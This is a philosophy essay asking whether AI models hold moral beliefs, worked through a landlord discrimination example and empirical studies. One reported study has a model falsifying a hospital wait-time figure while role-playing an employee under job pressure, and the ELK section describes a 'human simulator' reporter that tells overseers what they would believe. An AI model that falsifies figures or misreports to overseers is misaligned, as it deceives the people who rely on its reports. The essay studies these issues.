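In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he had not meant to reduce the systems to word statistics. He thinks belief is tied to behaviour, and a bare language model doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does behave, but Shanahan would still use "belief" for it only with caveats, which become less necessary as systems grow more sophisticated. He and the interpretationists therefore disagree more about how much behaviour belief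 requires than about what belief is. By his standard, a system that has run the landlord's lettings for a year is a better candidate than one that has only filled in an ethics questionnaire.

### A judge or a reporter

Suppose the system that handles the landlord's post says the refusals are wrong. We could interpret it as a judge, which assesses the refusals and has a moral belief about them, or as a reporter, which tells us what some group thinks. Both interpretations explain why it condemns beating a stranger for fun. They also explain why it can give reasons, since a reporter can predict the reasons people would offer.

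The interpretations differ in how the system should respond to correction. If a resident objects that 80% of the town approves of the refusals, a reporter of local opinion should admit its mistake, whereas a judge should say that the figure doesn't settle whether the refusals are wrong. It also favours the judge interpretation if the system recommends a fair lettings policy while predicting that the policy will be unpopular, provided that its instructions did not ask for fairness.

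It is harder to rule out that the system reports the views of the raters who shaped its post-training, but the principle of charity can help. Suppose we give the system good evidence that the raters have changed their minds, and it still condemns the refusals. If it is reporting the raters' views, it must be ignoring plain evidence about them, a failure we don't have to ascribe to it if we interpret it as a judge. And if no news about anyone's opinion would ever change its verdict, the reporter interpretation no longer helps to explain what it does.

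An interpretationist could then conclude that the system is a judge, with no hidden fact left to discover. A functionalist would be less sure, because the verdict might still come from an internal estimate of the raters' views that no prompt can change.

### Do decisions follow verdicts?

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the study of people who witness a crime, asked the six models a third question, "Do you report it in that situation?" The models' decisions followed their judgements of what is right. On average, they answered that they would report the crime more than 90% of the time, but predicted that people would do so only about half the time. Closeness to the culprit affected their decisions much less than their predictions.

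A system that simply imitated expected human conduct would answer "Do you report it?" and "Do people report it?" the same way. These models didn't, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as imitating conduct. But they could still be giving the moral verdicts they expect from people, since the study didn't include a question about what people would call right.

The decisions were also hypothetical. Each was a "yes" or "no" with a short reason, and nobody was reported to the police. A language model has no brother to protect, so it may answer "Do you report it?" as if it asked what one should do. The paper acknowledges that models tend to give idealised answers when asked to decide.

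### Acting against a verdict

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests how models behave when tempted. In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital whose average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which of three options is right: entering the true figure, entering 29 or asking for more time. In a separate conversation, the model plays Dana and chooses an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when playing Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

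The full set contained 248 scenarios, each paired with a version without the pressure. The main analysis covered 136 in which OLMo-3 had a stable judgement and its choices were mixed or mostly against the rule at stake. In 19% of the scenarios where the results allowed a comparison, the model usually chose the option it had judged wrong. The figure was 10% without the pressure and 58% when the prompt ordered the model to break the rule. Because Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios by how the model behaved, the 19% figure doesn't measure how often it acts against its judgement in general.

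The effect of pressure on this measure is uncertain. Matched scenarios differed by 10 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 19). On a finer measure, the probability the model gave to the forbidden option, the effect was 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6). The effect was 7.9 points (2.9 to 12.8) in scenarios where the model gave the same judgement in all four wordings. It should have been smaller in those scenarios if unstable judgements had produced it.

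An interpretationist can ascribe moral beliefs to a system that sometimes acts against them, as we do with weak-willed people. The belief explains what the system usually does, and temptation explains the lapses. But some of OLMo-3's lapses have a simpler explanation. It reasoned before giving its judgement, whereas it had to choose an action immediately, with a single letter. This may be why it contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios even without pressure. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement.

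A further experiment complicates the comparison with weakness of will. Reblitz-Richardson wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule and away from protecting that person. This suggests a third interpretation, that the model mainly follows stated rules. If the landlord's office manual required the refusals, such a system might write the letters even after careful reasoning.

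The gap between judgement and action also depends on post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap, but any gap in Tulu 3, which a different developer built from the same pretrained model, was too small for the study to detect. Even so, Tulu 3 might only be acting on a prediction of what most people would advise.

### Verdicts that change with the telling

If a system's verdict changes when neither the act nor public opinion has changed, the system is hard to interpret either as a moral believer or as a predictor of what people will say. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for such changes using 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The researchers then changed how the story was told or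 how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often verdicts changed, averaged over the models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits to the story | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift blame | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
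| No instruction to judge | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the answers no more than running the same prompt again did, but retelling the story changed them much more. The retellings, in either the first or the third person, left out the forum's characteristic language. This result doesn't favour either interpretation. A system that reports Reddit opinion might well change its answer once a story no longer looked like a Reddit post, but a system that makes its own moral judgements might also do so, because it might trust a neutral account more than the narrator's own.

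The added remarks are more informative. When narrators mentioned that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Someone who was merely repeating the acquaintances' opinion would have changed their verdict far more often, while a judge might reasonably give that opinion a little weight. The models weren't simply flattering narrators either, since verdicts against narrators rose by 1.9 points when they added that they had done nothing wrong. In one case, a narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him after he added this protest.

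Without an instruction to judge, the models mostly gave support and practical advice. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the structured prompt produces the "moral judge" seen in other studies. The 55% figure is probably inflated, because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories. Two people who sorted a sample agreed only about two-thirds of the time. A person can also think a friend behaved badly but offer comfort instead of saying so. But if a model condemns someone only when instructed to give a verdict, its behaviour gives us much less reason to ascribe a moral belief to it.

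In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant material, such as a short story about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before a moral question. In hard dilemmas, the stories shifted the probability of a model's choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral option by about 30 points. For judgements of everyday behaviour, the largest average shift was 48 points, in Gemma-3-4B.

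Llama's 30-point fall may have had little to do with mood. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the rate of moral choices by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's fall came from adding a story of any kind. Mood did affect Gemma-3-4B, which was 53 points more likely to call everyday acts wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Three of the four models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and stronger models may give steadier answers.

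Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, finding them more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. We still attribute moral beliefs to these people, because an interpreter can allow for some irrelevant influences as long as the belief explains most of what someone does.

### Is behaviour stable enough to interpret?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act on beliefs and desires. They find good evidence that models do represent the world. They think the crucial question about action is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. The way models play games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive.

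*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for the argument that language models have no beliefs because their behaviour is unstable, and describes it as an attempt to undercut one justification for ascribing mental states to them. Undercutting that justification doesn't by itself show that the states are absent. But an interpretationist can't completely separate the two, because on this view a system has no beliefs if no ascription of beliefs makes good sense of everything it does and would do.

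Chalmers replies that a consistent core of behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs. Where a model's behaviour is inconsistent, it may lack them. The Reddit results fit this reply. A model's verdict changed in 8.9% of the altered stories when it had originally blamed only the other party, compared with 54% when it had originally blamed nobody. The models might therefore have moral quasi-beliefs about clear mistreatment but none about whether to question a partner's choice of tea, on which many people have no settled view either.

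### Is interpretation too cheap?

Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba with a map behaves as though it believes the flat has a certain shape and wants to cover the floor. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. A filter that blocks any letter containing the word "religion" might likewise seem to believe that the landlord acts wrongly.

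Interpretationists can answer that ascribing a belief is justified only if it explains something that a simpler description doesn't. The description "it blocks letters that contain a certain word" predicts everything the filter does, including its failure to stop a refusal letter that never mentions religion. The moral interpretation would wrongly predict that the filter stops that letter. A moral interpretation becomes useful only when a system recognises the same injustice under an unfamiliar description, such as a landlord rejecting everyone who asks for Friday afternoons off to pray.

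This reply works against the filter but not against a sophisticated pure predictor, which would also recognise the new case by predicting that people would object. Interpretationists hold that the predictor lacks the moral belief only if it would behave differently from a believer in some situation, such as when told that nobody objects. Their critics think that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in what they believe. According to Chalmers, most philosophers deny that being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief.

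Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs when they see behaviour that, on that theory, is evidence of belief. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 30% chance of being true, and new evidence raises the probability that a system has moral beliefs, assuming interpretationism, from 20% to 60%. Interpretationism's contribution to their overall confidence that the system has moral beliefs then rises from 6% to 18%.

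### The role-play objection

A model that condemns the landlord may be playing a character who condemns him. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a "persona selection model" in which a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. On this view, we might accept "the Assistant thinks the landlord acts wrongly" as we accept "Hamlet suspects his uncle", without implying that anyone has the thought.

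In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects to quasi-belief because a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if a user tells it to act as a villain. Congdon thinks that something a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction of what a character would say in that context. The system would then be a pure predictor that forecasts the verdicts of one fictional person instead of those of a town.

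But people playing a role say things they don't believe. If a resident plays the landlord in the town's theatre and defends the refusals on stage, we judge the resident's own view by how they behave after the performance. Schwitzgebel makes a similar allowance for method actors, whose usual dispositions are masked while they prepare a part. So if a prompt can make a model speak as a villain, that doesn't show the model has no other view.

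It is difficult to find behaviour outside the role. Researchers could cast a system as the landlord's defender in a play and then, in the same conversation, give it what appears to be a real family's application. If the system processed the application fairly, that would suggest it has a view that persists regardless of the role. If it rejected the family, the role would have determined what it did as well as what it said. Even fair processing might not be behaviour outside a role, because the system might have returned to the role of the Assistant.

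For an interpretationist, that last possibility may not matter. If a character governs everything a system does, including its decisions about real tenants, ascribing the character's beliefs to the system best explains its behaviour. An actor is different because the character's beliefs don't explain what the actor does outside the part. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that it matters for AI risk whether models merely tend to play deceptive agents or really are such agents, and they propose criteria for testing this.

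### Which entity would hold the belief?

The belief about the landlord might belong to the model, to the Assistant persona or to a single conversation. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity. Whether two contradictory replies come from one believer or two depends on which boundary we choose.

Chalmers prefers to treat the conversation as the thing that holds beliefs. As Congdon summarises the argument, a model's parameters are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. The computer is no better a candidate, because one machine serves many users and a single conversation may move between machines. The conversation continues as a thread, a series of computations that each take over the memory of the conversation so far. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Simon Goldstein similarly suggests that each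 conversation may be an agent with its own beliefs. He worries that people talk about personas because they are looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model.

Reblitz-Richardson asked for OLMo-3's judgement in one conversation and its action in another. If the believer is the thread, one agent said that Dana should enter the true figure and a different agent entered 29, so neither acted against its own judgement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* and the Reddit study have the same problem, since they also compared separate replies.

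Asking everything in one conversation would keep the believer the same, but the first answer could influence the next. Researchers could instead let a conversation about the landlord develop, copy it, and ask for a verdict in one copy and for the refusal letter in another. Both replies would then come from agents with the same history, and neither reply could influence the other.

Congdon doubts that threads have clear boundaries either. A developer can switch models mid-conversation, or even from one word to the next, and the replies may remain coherent. If a user tells the system to answer only as a Python interpreter, the thread continues but little of the earlier character is left.

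An interpretationist can use a system's behaviour to decide whether a moral belief belongs to the persona or only to a single conversation thread. If a verdict appears only after a user has argued for it, and is absent from every new conversation, it belongs at most to that thread. If the system condemns the landlord in thousands of unrelated conversations and acts accordingly, ascribing the belief to the persona explains the pattern more simply than ascribing it separately to thousands of short-lived agents. Congdon thinks such persistent attitudes are rare in current models but offers one example, the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

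## Does what a system was trained to do settle what its moral states mean?

Functionalists and interpretationists ask only how a system works and how it would behave, so they could assess a system created this morning. The teleosemantic test also requires a history of selection, which for an AI system is mostly its training. A system that condemns the landlord may believe that the landlord acts wrongly if training preserved the state behind the word "wrong" because it tracked wrongness. If training preserved that state because it tracked opinion, the system is only predicting what people will say.

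### From function to content

In teleosemantics, the function of a kind of state is the past effect that explains why that kind survived and spread. This selection usually happens through evolution, but Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, also allows for social and individual learning. The effect can be rare. A rabbit's alarm state may respond to the wind ten times for every fox, but its function is still to detect foxes if detecting them explains why rabbits have it.

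Functions help because causes alone don't determine what a state is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when someone sees a horse in poor light. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog or badly lit horse", and nobody could mistake a horse for a dog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Teleosemanticists answer that the state's function is to indicate dogs, so it misrepresents the horse. A system's "wrong" state may likewise respond to cruel acts, unpopular acts and acts described in angry language. Its function is supposed to determine which of these it is about.

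Input-based theories are one of the two main accounts of how a function gives a state descriptive content. They hold that a state describes whatever it has the function of indicating. If a gland has the function of releasing adrenaline when a predator is near, a surge of adrenaline describes a predator as near, even when only the wind set it off.

In output-based theories, which Ruth Millikan developed, a state's meaning depends on the mechanism that uses it. For example, a toad has a mechanism that uses a brain state to aim its tongue. Past snaps fed toads when food was in that direction, so the state means that food is there. Millikan treats ordinary beliefs the same way. Someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard may help them stay dry or work out whether a friend has returned it. Unless they are lucky, it does either only if the umbrella is there.

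Both kinds of theory can also explain directive content. A state has directive content if its function is to bring something about. For example, the function of a desire for chocolate is to get its owner some chocolate.

Millikan's example of a state with both kinds of content is a hen's food call. The call brings chicks to food, which is presumably why hens still make it, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". It can bring them to food only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". The chick runs to the hen when it hears the call, without first forming a belief about food, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do.

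### What human moral judgements are for

Sinclair applies this theory to human moral judgements. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that the capacity for moral judgement is an evolved adaptation with a single function. People who live together often face problems with several cooperative solutions. Everyone does better under any of these than without cooperation, but different people do best under different ones. For example, a group could spend ten minutes a day grooming for parasites, or two hours. Ten minutes suits members who resist parasites well but are bad at fighting off predators, because the group can keep moving, while two hours suits members with the opposite strengths. Evolution is too slow to settle each new problem, and fighting over it is harmful. Moral discussion lets people negotiate a solution, backed by the threat of sanctions.

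For this to work, a moral judgement has to influence the conduct of the person who makes it, and that person has to be ready to voice it. Sinclair concludes that the function of judging an act wrong is to produce a stable, mutually beneficial pattern of behaviour that excludes the act. This function gives the judgement directive content, roughly "stop it, disapprove of it, and disapprove of anyone who doesn't". A judgement about something new, such as cloning, can still have this function because the capacity that produces it has the right history.

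It is less clear whether the judgement also describes anything. The philosopher Allan Gibbard doubted it, because people can coordinate by aligning their attitudes without those attitudes corresponding to any fact about the acts. In reply, Sinclair describes a group that needs to agree quickly on which sexual practices are wrong and decides to condemn whatever Anna condemns. The members' attitudes match at once, but Anna thinks that all sexual relations are wrong, so many of their desires go unsatisfied and the population plummets. If moral judgements served only to coordinate people, the group's judgements would have performed that function perfectly. Sinclair thinks they failed, because the function of moral judgements is to coordinate people for mutual benefit, and they can do that reliably only if they are sensitive to which patterns of behaviour benefit people.

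Input-based and output-based theories both lead him to conclude that judging an act wrong has a double content, like the hen's call: "this act is part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern; stop it".

On Sinclair's account, Anna's followers make real moral judgements, even though all they need to know about an act is what Anna would say about it. They inherited their capacity for moral judgement from people whose judgements steered groups towards mutual benefit. When they call sex wrong, their judgement therefore means that sex is part of a harmful pattern, which is false. If developers instead trained a system from scratch and rewarded it only for matching Anna's verdicts, its "wrong" state would have no such history. The state's function would be to indicate what Anna condemns, so when the system called sex wrong, its verdict would mean that Anna condemns sex, which is true. Two verdicts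 in the same words, reached by the same method, can therefore differ in meaning and even in truth.

As Sinclair recognises, the content he derives is not quite the content of "wrong". Someone who accepts that a practice is mutually disadvantageous can still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. The landlord case raises a further difficulty, which is who counts as part of the group. The residents who object are right if the group includes the families, since the refusals then don't benefit everyone. But if it includes only the present residents, the refusals might belong to a pattern that suits them all, and the objectors would be mistaken. The evolutionary story is about people who interact with one another, so it leaves the boundary of the group vague in cases where exclusion is the moral issue.

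### Bergman's bargaining problem

Bergman (2021) starts from the same premises in *Bargaining and descriptive content* and argues that moral judgements have no descriptive content. In Bergman's example, Peter and Paul need food and warmth. One has to hunt while the other tends the fire, and both would rather tend the fire. Peter judges it right that he tends the fire and Paul hunts, and Paul judges the reverse. Each arrangement benefits both men, so on Sinclair's account both judgements are correct. But at most one can succeed in guiding what they do.

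Judgements of wrongness face a similar problem. Peter's staying by the fire is part of a good arrangement, in which Paul hunts, and also part of a disastrous one, in which nobody hunts, so it counts as both right and wrong.

Bergman thinks that a state's content should include every specific condition the state needs to perform its function in the normal way. On this view, an act is right only if it belongs to the single best arrangement for the group, where "best" means having whatever feature has regularly made some moral judgements prevail over others. Bergman doubts that any such feature exists. A group may favour an arrangement because it brings large benefits, is easy to follow, has powerful supporters or resembles past practice. When these considerations conflict, the result depends on bargaining skill, who knows what, and scheming. Any formula for weighing them would sometimes rank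 a losing arrangement slightly above the winner, even though the winner would have succeeded no more by luck than usual.

Moral judgements would then resemble desires. Someone who wants a sugary snack may find one in the kitchen, buy one or steal one, so no particular fact about the world has to be true for the desire to serve its function. On Bergman's view, moral judgements are competing attempts to influence what people do.

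Bergman admits that this is an argument from ignorance, since someone may yet find a regularity in how bargaining turns out. The argument also depends on including every specific condition for success in the content. Sinclair could say that one such condition, mutual benefit, is enough for descriptive content, and that Peter and Paul clash in what their judgements direct people to do. Bergman replies that there is no principled reason to leave out the other conditions. Both positions are hard to dismiss, and the premises they share about the evolution of morality are uncertain.

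The disagreement affects what training an AI system would have to achieve. If Sinclair is right, a system could share half of the content of a human moral judgement by having a state whose function is to indicate harmful patterns. If Bergman is right, indicating things, however accurately, would give the system no part of the objecting residents' moral judgement. It would need states whose function is to stop such conduct. On both accounts, as in Bedke's purposivism, a state can fail to fulfil its function, so a system could make a moral judgement even if that judgement failed to move it on some occasion.

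### What text prediction selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein say that training is a kind of selection. It preserves the arrangements of a model's parameters that reduce error, much as natural selection preserves traits that help animals survive. Mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm changes each parameter in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because both processes create a difference between success and failure.

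In pretraining, a model succeeds by assigning high probability to the word that actually comes next. Iwan Williams (2025) gives an example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anybody hears about it. A model that completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" now gives a false answer, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict text, because people continue to write "Warsaw". Similarly, a base model that continues "Turning the families away was" with "wrong" succeeds if writers would probably use that word there, whether or not turning the families away was wrong.

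Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pretraining gives a model's states any function that involves the world. The model's task would be the same if it were learning to continue texts in an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing.

The function of a model's outputs doesn't settle the function of each of its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that tracking the world may be a good way to predict text, as when some grasp of physics helps a model continue a physics textbook. Iwan Williams describes a model that represents the real capitals and then adjusts its answer when the writer of the text seems bad at geography. One of that model's intermediate states has the function of representing the capitals correctly, even though its outputs have the function of matching text.

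To predict the letters in the town's newspaper, it helps to represent what happened to the families, because that is part of what angers some of the writers. Training would preserve a separate representation of wrongness only if it improved on the predictions the model could already make from the harm, the landlord's motive and the writers' prejudices. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, might expect it to if they also think that people often condemn acts because the acts are wrong. Someone who thinks that harm, motive and prejudice fully explain what people write would expect no improvement. It is easier to explain why a model would represent the content that Sinclair derives, because whether a practice leaves everyone worse off is an ordinary fact that could help predict which practices people condemn.

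Iwan Williams proposes an experiment for the geographical case. Researchers would shift a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the pairs of words that people most often write together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". They would see which change improves the model's performance at its own task more. For a base model, they should count probable answers as successes, even if those answers are false. A moral version would again need an agreed list of acts that are popular but wrong.

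### What human ratings and written principles select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next word, from the further functions it performs by doing so. In post-training, human raters often rank answers partly by whether they are true. A model rewarded for true answers acquires the function of producing them, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. It can do so even though it learned about the world only through other people's words. Most people learned about enriched uranium the same way, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

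Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively small step in training should determine whether a system has meaningful states, since base models already write impressive text. This objection is weaker against the claim that post-training changes what an existing state is for. A few weeks of training can teach a dog to use its nose to detect explosives rather than find food, even though the nose itself is almost entirely a product of evolution.

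Conclusions about training on factual answers are hard to extend to moral ones, because raters can't check moral answers in the same way. When a rater uses an atlas to check an answer about a country's capital, the reward depends on where the capital is. No reference work settles whether a landlord acted wrongly, so the reward for that answer depends on the rater's own verdict. Human raters are also often replaced by a reward model, which only predicts how they would rank answers. Training may therefore reinforce or discourage a language model's moral answers based on a prediction of what people would approve of.

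Developers can instead have a second model compare answers with written principles. Suppose one principle forbids helping with religious discrimination. An answer about the landlord is then rewarded because the refusals are religious discrimination, whatever the town thinks of them. The state that produces such answers could acquire the function of indicating religious discrimination. That function is clearly different from predicting opinion, but "this is religious discrimination" still does not mean "this is wrong". If the principle is simply to avoid wrongdoing, the reward depends on what the second model classifies as wrong, just as it would otherwise depend on a rater's judgment.

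### Rewarding what a system does

When developers reward a system's conduct, its states can also have directive content. An agent that handles letters for many landlords might be rewarded for declining to send discriminatory refusals. Training might then preserve a state that detects such refusals and stops the agent from sending them. That state would be much like the hen's call, with content such as "this is a discriminatory refusal; don't send it".

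A state that directs only the agent's own conduct, and that survived because developers approved of the results, would lack part of the function that Sinclair gives to moral judgements. A closer match would require something like a simulated town where many agents share housing, each earns rewards for its own welfare, and they can criticise one another's behaviour. If the habit of calling certain acts wrong survived there because it led to arrangements that benefited all of them, the state behind it would have the coordinating function that Sinclair describes, even though no one had rewarded a moral verdict.

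### Two contents, one reward

Even a complete record of training may not determine the content of a moral state. Suppose that developers train a system on 1,000 stories about landlords, with the landlord acting wrongly in 600 and acceptably in 400. Assume that each story has a correct verdict and that the rater always gives it. The system earns one point for each verdict that matches the rater's. It will score 1,000 whether it has learned to detect wrongness or to detect what the rater would call wrong.

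The system then reads a new story in which a landlord politely tells a family that the flat is taken. Hundreds of pages of records attached to the story show that the flat was empty and that the landlord rejected everyone of the family's religion. The rater would not have time to read the records and would call the landlord's conduct acceptable.

| | Points on the 1,000 training stories | Verdict on the new story |
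|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 1,000 | Wrong |
| "The rater would call it wrong" | 1,000 | Acceptable |

A teleosemanticist has to determine what a system's moral states mean from its training, so the system's later answer to a new story can't settle the question. Suppose the story describes a wrong act that the rater would accept, and the system says "acceptable". It may have correctly predicted the rater's verdict, or it may have misjudged whether the act was wrong. Selection by reward can't decide between these two readings, because in every training story the rater condemned exactly the acts that were wrong.

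One way to decide between the rater's verdict and wrongness is to ask what training would have rewarded if the two had differed. Suppose the developers had added ten stories that the rater misjudged. A system that followed the rater would have scored 1,010, while one that followed wrongness would have stayed at 1,000. This suggests that training rewarded agreement with the rater all along. The argument is good, but it relies on a training run that never took place, and not every teleosemanticist will accept that.

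Training a system to match raters' moral judgements may not make its moral states mere predictions of what raters will say. A factory may adjust each new thermometer until it agrees with a reference thermometer, yet we say the new ones are for measuring temperature, not for predicting the reference, because the factory uses the reference for its accuracy and would replace it if it gave the wrong boiling point for water. Developers may similarly choose raters for their good judgement and replace those who judge badly, but they have no independent check on the raters comparable to the boiling point of water.

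Teleosemanticists disagree even about what a toad's state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that it represents something small, dark and moving, while in Sinclair's simplified version of the example it represents food. On the first approach, the system's "wrong" state might represent features that a story mentions, such as a landlord asking about religion. On the second, it would represent whatever explains why using the state brought rewards. The immediate explanation is that the rater would condemn the act. Wrongness is part of the explanation only if the rater condemns acts because they are wrong, which moral realists believe and others deny.

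Developers could try to remove the ambiguity by including stories that the rater misjudges and rewarding the system for disagreeing. But someone would have to decide which stories those are, and the system might learn to predict that person's verdicts instead.

### Honest reporters and human simulators

Christiano and colleagues faced a factual version of this problem with the diamond in the vault. They first suggested training the reporter only on easy cases, where a weak AI system ran the vault and humans could follow everything it did and mark the reporter's answers correctly. They hoped the reporter would remain honest in cases that humans couldn't follow. To see how this could fail, they pictured the AI system and the human as each having a network of variables linked by probabilities. Some variables stand for what the camera records, and others for hidden facts such as whether the diamond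 is in the room.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes two reporters that might result. One uses "direct translation", which maps the AI system's network to the corresponding parts of the human's. The other, a "human simulator", translates only the observations and then works out what the human would infer from them.

Some later proposals tried to expose a human simulator by testing whether it would help with other tasks that involve predicting humans. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a human simulator so scrambled that it answers its own questions well but is useless for anything else. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this simulator could still be simpler and faster than an honest reporter, so a preference for simple reporters wouldn't exclude it.

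In the landlord story with the long records, the "wrong" state might be a human simulator in this sense. A direct translator would mention the empty flat. But Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are "not philosophically fraught", where the AI system clearly has the answer and the difficulty is extracting it. A system that has inferred that the flat was empty, and why the landlord lied, may have no separate variable for wrongness that a direct translator could report.

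A rater can also go wrong in two ways. They may not know that the flat was empty, or they may know and see nothing wrong with turning the family away. An honest report of the facts corrects only the first mistake. Even if developers found a way to stop systems from simulating a poorly informed rater, training could still produce a state that indicates what the rater would say if they knew all the facts. If the rater is prejudiced, what they would say can still differ from what is wrong.

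### Swampman and later use

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, known as Swampman, talks and behaves like the original. Yet the classical version of teleosemantics surprisingly implies that Swampman's states mean nothing, because it bases meaning on a history of selection, and Swampman has none.

A fault could likewise fill a computer's memory with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of a model that condemns the landlord. On the teleosemantic test, the resulting model's "wrong" state would be about neither wrongness nor anyone's opinion, because its parameters didn't come from training. This doesn't apply to ordinary copies of a model, whose parameters come from the original's training.

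Many philosophers regard Swampman as a reason to reject teleosemantics. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that it acquires some as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from what succeeds. On Shea's view, function can come from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from a behaviour's contribution to the individual's survival.

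Later use could therefore also change the content of a trained model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can happen within a single conversation. A prompt with a few worked examples, such as colour names paired with numerical codes, sets a standard that the model's next answers can meet or miss. The model's state then has the function of meeting that standard until the conversation ends. If the examples were a housing officer's past decisions, the function would be to match that officer's decisions, so the state would again be a prediction. If they were cases in which a rule had left tenants better or worse off, the function would concern what happens to tenants.

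A function that lasts longer would need a process that lasts longer. A model whose parameters stay fixed doesn't learn from its users, but people still decide whether to keep it, and developers may train its successors on its conversations. In Sinclair's example, a mallet is for breaking chocolate eggs as soon as someone uses it to break one, which suggests that a function can arise even faster. But a single use of a model shows only what that user wants from a verdict, and users want different things.

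Suppose the landlord's town consults a model about housing disputes for ten years. If the town keeps using it because disputes that follow its verdicts end in arrangements that everyone can accept, the state that produces those verdicts begins to acquire the function that Sinclair attributes to human moral judgements, whatever the original raters rewarded. If the town instead keeps using it because residents enjoy hearing that they were right, the state acquires the function of indicating what residents want to hear. The model could have the same parameters and give the same verdicts in both cases.

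## Can an AI system assert that an act is wrong, and would that show belief?

On the assertion-based test, a system believes that the landlord acts wrongly if it can sincerely assert this and others can hold it to what it asserts. A town that consulted a model about housing for ten years might come to treat its verdicts like those of a respected neighbour, quoting them and complaining if the model contradicted itself.

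People can say "The landlord is acting wrongly" without asserting it themselves. A resident may say it to test a microphone, a pollster may say it when reading out tenants' survey answers, and a council spokesperson may say it on the council's behalf. If the landlord turns out to have been keeping everyone out of unsafe flats, a resident who asserted the sentence as their own view should take it back. The council would have to withdraw its spokesperson's statement, but the pollster would have nothing to take back unless the survey misreported the tenants.

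If a pure predictor can assert anything, it can assert that 80% of residents approve. To pass the test, a system would have to assert on its own account that the landlord acts wrongly.

### What an assertion implies about the speaker

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion by whether they define it in terms of its norms, its causes, its effects or the commitments it brings. They suspect that existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and predict that more abstract versions would fit machines.

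Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find it more plausible that an asserter only needs to be capable of believing or disbelieving what they say. They prefer this to a traditional view, on which to assert something is to express a belief in it, because liars assert things they don't believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that machines made assertions only in an impoverished sense, because real asserters can decide whether to say what they believe.

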